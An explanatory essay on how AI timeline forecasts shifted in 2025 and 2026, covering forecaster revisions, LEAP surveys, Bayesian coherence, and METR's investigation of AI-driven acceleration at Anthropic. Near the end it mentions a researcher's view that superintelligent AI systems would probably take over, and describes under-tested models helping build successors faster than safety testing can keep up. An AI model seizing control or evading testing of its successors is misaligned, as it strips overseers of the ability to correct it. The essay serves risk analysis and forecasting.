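The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) since well before then. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. Most come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row subtracts the shift of about 18 months that the group announced in April 2026.

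| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his date later by almost four years during 2025, and many others also moved theirs later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published forecasts of about 15 people and groups, and finds only one forecaster, Benjamin Todd, who moved to an earlier date during 2025.

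Some forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 even though METR's doubling time was getting shorter. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained why in August, after the release of GPT-5. Greenblatt agreed that horizons had grown about 50% faster in 2025 than they had historically, but had thought at the start of the year that progress might be much faster, with horizons reaching eight hours by August as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt therefore cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and the probability by 2033 from 50% to 45%.

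Greenblatt updated by comparing the measurement with the forecast. Fast progress is evidence for early AGI only if it is faster than the person expected, so the same chart can lead a bullish forecaster to a later date and a sceptical one to an earlier date. Greenblatt also reasoned that, for the nearer date to hold, models would probably have to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which required a doubling every 96 days. Greenblatt expected a doubling every 170 days, and thought getting from such a model to full automation would take well over a year.

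Much of Lifland's movement came more from changes in how Lifland reasoned from the evidence than from events. In July, Lifland pushed the forecast back two years after finding errors in the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. By November, Lifland had pushed it back two more years after seeing early results from a new model. Someone who had built a better model earlier could have made these changes in 2024.

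In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasters as having predicted too much progress.

### Earlier dates in 2026

The trend then reversed quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes having just finished a video about why experts' dates were getting later when the dates began getting earlier. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found could work on substantial projects unsupervised. The obstacles that sceptics had named, such as models' inability to keep learning after training, all remained. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster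 in FutureSearch's comparison who changed a date moved it earlier.

Cotra's revision was the quickest. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra found it implausible that the horizon would double only once more in the remaining ten months. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

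METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to its replacement. The comparison is rough, because METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then and the figure covers only public models. Even so, it suggests that Cotra's January forecast was good and that the February measurement, with its very wide interval, deserved less weight than it got. Greenblatt's much-criticised cautious forecast also looks fairly close. One doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's release gives about 15 hours by METR's November update, which is less than one doubling below 27 hours.

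In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved up their forecasts for an "automated coder", which they define as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

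A rough calculation, which the group does not make, separates the effects of the two changes. The best model in April had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Reaching three work-years would take 12 more doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one work-year removes another six months. The faster trend therefore accounts for about three quarters of the reduction, and a changed judgement about the required horizon accounts for the rest. The remaining wait of about 42 months would put the automated coder in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 therefore depends on successive doublings taking less time, for which METR's chart gives little evidence.

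In the same month, Greenblatt changed direction in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), raising the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt had set AI agents to work on two software projects that would each take a person years, and judged that they completed several months' worth of useful work. Progress on these projects was easy to check automatically. Greenblatt now estimated that 50% time horizons on such tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, having previously expected them to be four times as long.

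Greenblatt acknowledges that it is less clear how far this bears on the date of full automation. Most AI research either needs expensive experiments to check or depends on judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Models still had poor judgement of this kind, and it was improving more slowly than their coding. Greenblatt says the new probabilities could easily change on further reflection.

By August the AI Futures Project had come to consider the time horizon a weak basis for dates, because no one knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set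 the required uplift at 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That again gives a date in the first half of 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The update also clarified that its forecasts assume no one deliberately slows AI development. Only some of the authors had assumed this before, so the group's earlier and later dates are not fully comparable.

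The largest jump came in November, in response to METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a leading laboratory will probably have an AI in 2027 that makes its human researchers unnecessary, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

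### The LEAP panel

People who forecast AI full time may be unusually inclined to expect AGI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a wider group that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

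The panel's medians, which news reports often give as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional forecasts. The institute first asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked in what year they would agree, assuming that they did. Someone who held the median expert's views on both questions would put the probability of AGI at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and at 50% by the later 2050s.

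The panel also forecast the 80% time horizons that METR measures. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The median expert had therefore forecast that the old long-run trend would hold, more than a year after METR first reported signs of faster growth. The expert forecast for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success implied even slower growth. At seven months per doubling, that horizon would arrive in late 2027, but the median expert said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or many of them answered each question without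 checking it against their other answer.

### What a coherent person should expect

Forecasters moved their dates later together, then earlier together. From this, FutureSearch draws the common conclusion that good Bayesians should not be able to predict which way they will update next. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows that this is wrong as stated. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, is 99% sure of becoming more confident. Their expected change in confidence is still zero, because a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances a 1% chance of losing 99.

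The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If e ranges over everything a person might learn, then

P(D) = sum over e of P(e) × P(D | e)

The right-hand side is the average of the person's possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is, and it must equal their present credence. In an invented example, someone has a 10% credence in catastrophe and sees a 40% chance that next year's models will raise it to 19%. That possibility contributes 7.6 points to the average, so the other 60% must contribute 2.4, which means their credence has to fall to 4% if the rise doesn't happen. If they would instead stay at 10%, their average future credence is 13.6%, and their present credence should already be 13.6%.

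Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because a distant prospect does not feel real. They predict that AI will become very capable but do not feel alarmed until they use it. In 2021, for example, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened when facing such systems than an 8% risk would warrant, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

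The rule also limits how likely a large rise in credence can be. If a credence has probability q of growing x-fold, those outcomes alone contribute qx times the present credence to the average, so q can't exceed 1/x. No one should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. This matters most for people with very low estimates. David Thorstad, a sceptic whom Carlsmith cites, had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

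Carlsmith raises the objection that a person's feelings about a new model may be a worse guide than a calm judgement made in advance, as with someone who is afraid of flying and knows that the fear will grow on the plane. People who expect to be alarmed later should let that affect their views now only if they trust their future judgement. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, because he will have seen more by then. But the same trust has to apply if his future self turns out to be less worried.

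### Do the revisions pass?

Coherence requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Median dates are a poor test of this because they can drift predictably even when the probabilities are coherent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI about a 13% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already, which puts the median five years away. If AGI doesn't arrive this year, the median will still be five years away, so the date will have moved a year later. The probability of AGI within the original five years will have fallen from 50% to about 43%, but the 87% chance of that fall is balanced by the 13% chance that AGI arrives this year and the probability rises to 100%.

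Waiting can explain some movement to later dates but none to earlier ones. It explains little of the change in 2025, when Kokotajlo's median moved almost four years in twelve months.

Greenblatt's figures of 25%, then 15%, then nearly 30% make a cleaner test because they concern almost the same event and deadline throughout. A coherent person at 15% could give at most an even chance to their credence ever doubling, so the rise to nearly 30% is unremarkable. For a coherent person, the squares of all future changes in a credence p have an expected sum of p × (1 − p), which is 0.19 at a starting credence of 25%. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes sum to only about 0.03, so the total movement isn't excessive, and reversing direction within eight months is compatible with reasoning well.

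Lifland's longer record is more suggestive of bias. Lifland's median moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By April 2025 Lifland's chance of AGI by 2036 must have been above 50%, since the median was 2031. By Carlsmith's bound, a coherent forecaster in 2021 would have given such a rise at most about a 20% chance. The rise doesn't prove bias on its own, and transformative AI and AGI are defined differently. But Lifland recalls discounting short timelines in 2021 because people who work on AI are prone to them, which may have biased the 2021 forecast.

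Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report. A good forecast can include one surprise that large, but Lifland and colleagues responded by looking for mistakes in the model. That was sensible, because the chance of an error in the model was probably already higher than 4%.

A long run of errors in one direction suggests that a forecaster's starting assumptions were wrong. The remedy is to move the next forecast by roughly the average of the past errors, before any new model appears. The recent record is mixed. Forecasters overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in early 2026, and Cotra may then have overcorrected. Up to 2024, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. The number of forecasters who moved their dates together adds little support to either conclusion,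 because they were reacting to the same few models.

Carlsmith also warns against misusing the rule. Someone whose old estimate was simply too low should say "oops" and correct it at once, rather than creep towards the right one to look consistent.

### The end date decides how much speed matters

To see how much the end date of a forecast matters, write the risk by some year as

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI arrives)

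with every event taking place by that year, and ignore catastrophes from weaker AI. If the second factor stays fixed, the risk can grow only as much as the probability of arrival does. Someone who gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 can raise that to 100% at most, which multiplies the risk by 1.25. Carlsmith has a version of this case in which a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and a tenth of waterfalls are deadly. Seeing that the waterfall is there raises the risk of death from 8% to 10%.

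Shorter timelines can raise the estimated risk of catastrophe far more over a short period than over a long one. If the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2030 goes from 10% to 30%, the risk from it by 2030 triples. Combining the median expert's answers in the LEAP survey gives a rough picture of how this effect shrinks as the end date gets later.

| End date | Probability that AGI has arrived | Most that certainty of arrival could multiply the risk |
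|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 5 |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 2065 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 2100 | 80% | 1.25 |

Greenblatt's revision in April doubled the probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028, so it would also double any risk by that date that depends on such automation. It has much less effect on the risk by 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who changed their dates most, already believed that AGI would be built eventually, so their revisions have almost no effect on the probability that it arrives this century or on the risk that depends on its arrival.

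The bound of 1.25 fails if the danger depends on when AI arrives, as it did in the earlier example of fast and slow worlds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving early, a 50% chance of arriving later this century, and a 20% chance of not arriving by 2100. If the risk is 20% after an early arrival and 5% after a late one, the overall risk is 8.5%. Learning that AI will arrive early raises it to 20%, an increase by a factor of about 2.4.

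## METR's investigation of what is speeding up Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, investigating what had sped up the company's AI progress, and published its findings on 5 November. A company's AI can start to improve faster because researchers found a better way to train it, or because AI systems have begun to do some of the research. A better training method raises the pace once, while AI systems doing research can keep raising it, since each model speeds up work on the next. Both causes may produce the same trend for a year or so, so the size of a speed-up is a poor guide to what will follow.

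### Access and findings

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, according to the list thezvi quotes from the report. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, with some sensitive topics off limits. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

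METR measured the pace with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

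METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, and only faster growth could explain faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

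Most of this help still goes through human researchers. According to Anthropic figures that Rodriguez gives in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Claude was doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. METR also looked for anything that might keep progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas. It found no clear obstacle, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this finding.

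### How solid the factor of two is

METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were close to 2. Adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

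Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher, reads the index as showing a speed-up of only about 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Both readings still show a speed-up, but a smaller one. METR had the compute figures and still ruled out faster scaling, which is a reason not to lower the estimate too far.

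Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's that shows how much can be lost between the two:

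pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the processing power used to run experiments rather than to train the final model. If it stays fixed, a twelvefold rise in effective labour raises the pace only 3.9 times, still far above METR's estimate. A 1.9-fold rise in pace would require researchers to be about 3.2 times as productive. In July, Kwa (2026) argued from Anthropic's public figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, since the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and others at METR disagree with the argument. Doubling researchers' output would raise the pace about 1.5 times.

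### Other explanations for the same curve

The economist Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that the acceleration was real. Tadepalli still disputes the 80%. More productive researchers want to run more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in proportion. If it does, the formula attributes 55% of the resulting speed-up to labour and 45% to compute. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli's estimate of the share is also below half.

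On this account, the compute is still part of the feedback, because Anthropic would have bought it only after AI had made it worth buying. But then the feedback can't run faster than the company can get chips, and a government could slow it by restricting R&D compute, as Tadepalli suggests.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers an explanation that needs no feedback at all. The pace of the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when, as Epoch AI describes, companies were turning to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The second could be the same change of method reaching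 Anthropic a year later.

METR partly agrees, saying that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its account therefore implies that those causes faded while AI's contribution grew. Rodriguez defends this account by saying that a breakthrough or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. That defence is weak if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's faster pace also continued in a roughly straight line after a single change of method. METR's better evidence is what it saw of how Anthropic's researchers use AI, but most of that is not public.

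### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a much sharper acceleration, which it attributes mostly to other causes. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

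In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of several OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

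*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) presents METR's analysis of this record. It fits two joined lines to the loss, which falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.70 and below. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

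The factor of seven is so high in large part because the years before it were slow. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then hardly changed for almost three years, until after GPT-5.2. The drop to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that a backlog should be the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and could then quickly use the compute it had built up. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

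OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, but adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also thinks AI could produce a great many pretraining advances as soon as 2027. If so, the feedback from AI to its own development could become strong after an acceleration that this feedback did little to cause.

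Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but agrees that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the earlier line too flat. But the change could not have produced the steep fall in 2026, long after the switch.

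Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the years when METR's time horizons began to double faster. A break in one measure therefore shows when one part of AI development changed, and the two breaks should not count as two observations of the same event.

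### From acceleration to feedback, and from feedback to risk

The numbers here are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research feedback is now the main cause of faster progress, and otherwise expects only one-off gains. Suppose also that an acceleration like Anthropic's has a probability of 0.6 if feedback is the main cause and 0.3 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that feedback is the main cause rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%.

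Measuring the acceleration more accurately cannot raise the ratio above 2, because the calculation already assumes that the acceleration happened. A larger acceleration would raise the ratio only if one-off gains were rarely that large, and OpenAI's sevenfold change was apparently a one-off gain of that size. nostalgebraist's argument lowers the ratio. If a late change of method raises the probability of such an acceleration without feedback to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the credence reaches only 34%.

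Evidence about the cause of the speedup can shift the estimated risk of catastrophe more. Suppose an investigation is three times as likely to find that AI is mainly responsible if feedback really is the main cause than if it isn't, and that the risk of catastrophe is 25% with feedback and 10% without.

| Evidence taken into account | Credence in feedback | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 14.5% |
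| Progress has accelerated | 46% | 16.9% |
| Also, an investigation finds that AI is the main cause | 72% | 20.8% |

The investigation adds more to the risk than the acceleration did, even though it reports no extra speed.

The gap between 25% and 10% reflects a judgement about safety testing. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and takes four months to test it. If the pace doubles, the next model is due after three months, and an inadequately tested model helps to build its successor. The company can hire more testers and catch up after a one-off gain, but with continuing feedback the interval may shrink again each time it catches up. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three. Any flaw the tests missed could also affect the model's research on its successor. AI could also speed up testing. Pachocki expects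 it to contribute to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to make the full possible acceleration in pretraining safe. People who think less preparation time does not raise the overall risk would put the two percentages closer together.

This does not imply that Anthropic's current models are especially dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

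### What would tell feedback from a one-off gain

If feedback is causing the speed-up, the speed-up should grow as the models improve, whereas after a one-off gain the index should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope or return to the old one. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, which, with a speed-up of 1.9, implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If feedback raised the speed-up to 2.5, the index would gain about 38 points over the next year. The nine extra points would be easy to see, unless Anthropic also did another unusually large training run that year.

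The timing of speedups inside a company gives earlier evidence of their cause. If AI is the cause, the teams that rely on it most should have sped up most, and soon after they received better models rather than when they adopted a new training method. METR asked for data by team, which may be why its view of the cause is firmer than any an outsider could form from the index. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to code unaided for hours, but this fits poorly with METR's view that other causes mattered most at the start.

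An experiment would be more direct. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to work without its newest model for a few months, keep their R&D compute the same, and compare their results with those of the other projects. This would slow the assigned projects, but that may not be a strong objection, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace.

### Weighing evidence that Anthropic removed

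Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

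The redactions are almost no evidence of feedback, because Anthropic would have as much reason to hide a valuable new training method as a valuable way of using Claude for research.

The public has METR's verdict but not the evidence behind it, so a reader should ask how often METR would reach that verdict if it were wrong. The ratio of 3 in the table could come from a 0.75 probability of the verdict if feedback is the main cause and a 0.25 probability if it is not. If METR never missed real feedback and the 0.25 stayed the same, the ratio would rise only to 4, and the credence to 77%. METR's rate of false alarms therefore limits how much the verdict can raise a reader's credence, however strong the hidden evidence is. Both probabilities have to take the acceleration as given, because METR used the published index in reaching its verdict.

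METR's record suggests that it does not simply endorse what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also discloses when redactions matter, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that there were no important redactions beyond those it noted. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models.

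However, METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project, so METR could have repeated their errors. For the same reason, McCandlish's remark that many of METR's conclusions match his own adds little evidence.

Outsiders can compare a public statement with the private version in one instance. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it was making two years of progress in one. Rodriguez adds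 that the company says in its latest filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed this threshold. Anthropic's omission made progress look slower than it was. This single case is weak evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its acceleration to impress investors.

### Who changed their minds

Readers reacted to the report differently. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He says he was seriously wrong and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, now sees about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year, and thinks that AI systems would then probably take over. If "probably" means more than half, there is at least about a one in six chance that companies build an AI within a year that goes on to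 take over. thezvi made only minor updates, having "already made major ones".

thezvi says that anyone making a major update now must have made a mistake earlier. This goes too far. Carlsmith's rule leaves room for large surprises, and Greenblatt's low estimate was not eccentric. In the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. By thezvi's own account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

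It is also easy to claim afterwards that one had already updated, but Greenblatt said in advance how he would update. In April he wrote, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that a true fourfold speed-up of staff would radically shorten his timelines, and that he thought such a speed-up very unlikely. METR did not find quite that large an effect, since by Greenblatt's formula even 1.9 times the pace requires only a 3.2-fold gain in labour, and less if R&D compute also grew. Still, his reaction in November was in the direction he had announced.

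Much of the disagreement may be about whom to believe. thezvi notes that people inside the AI companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating, and that six weeks before METR's report, an Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR, which sells no AI, looked at the data and agreed. People who had discounted the earlier statements because companies profit from looking powerful learned a great deal from this, while people who already believed them learned little.

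## The LEAP panel's risk forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The likelihood ratio depends on how much more dangerous someone considers rapid AI progress than slow progress. Few people who changed their minds after METR's report gave that comparison, and they mostly said how soon they now expect superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its LEAP panel to compare the risks, and the panel's answers can replace the invented figures in the earlier examples.

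### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the median expert's answers. The last column, which the institute does not report, is the odds under rapid progress divided by the odds under slow progress.

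| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.6 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5.4 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. The ratio for 2030 is much larger, but the slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts for that year differ by less than one percentage point.

"Slow" and "rapid" refer to what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, AI can manage a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study that uses the same scenarios, also describes a moderate one, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days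 and helps to run research laboratories.

### From scenarios to a likelihood ratio

The ratio of 5.4 for 2100 applies only to someone who goes from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress. Someone who starts evenly split between the two would estimate the risk by 2100 at 6%. Becoming certain of rapid progress would raise that estimate to 10%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

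An even split leaves out the moderate scenario, which the panel considers the most likely. In the full paper on the economic study, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues compare their results with a LEAP survey from February 2026. The survey's median forecasts were 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate progress and 20% for rapid progress. Scaled to total 100%, these become 25%, 54% and 21%.

An older LEAP figure, 23%, is the share of panellists whom experts expected to choose the "rapid" description of progress in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented it as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because someone can expect 23% of a panel to choose "rapid" and still be nearly certain that most will not.

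The institute's summary gives no risk for the moderate scenario, so the next table shows results for three assumed values for 2100: the slow scenario's risk, a value in between, and the rapid scenario's risk. The first column lists these values, and the other columns are calculated from them and the panel's medians.

| Assumed risk if progress is moderate | Overall risk | Likelihood ratio if progress is certainly rapid | Likelihood ratio if progress is certainly not slow |
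|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.7% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 4.5% | 5.0% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 8.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

### What a shorter doubling time adds

The last column is the most useful for updating on METR's trend, because a shorter doubling time is much stronger evidence against slow progress than for rapid progress. According to Karger and colleagues, AI in the slow scenario can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours by the end of 2030. METR's latest 50% horizon for public models is 27 hours. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but in software at least, AI already seems to have passed the slow scenario's 2030 level four years early.

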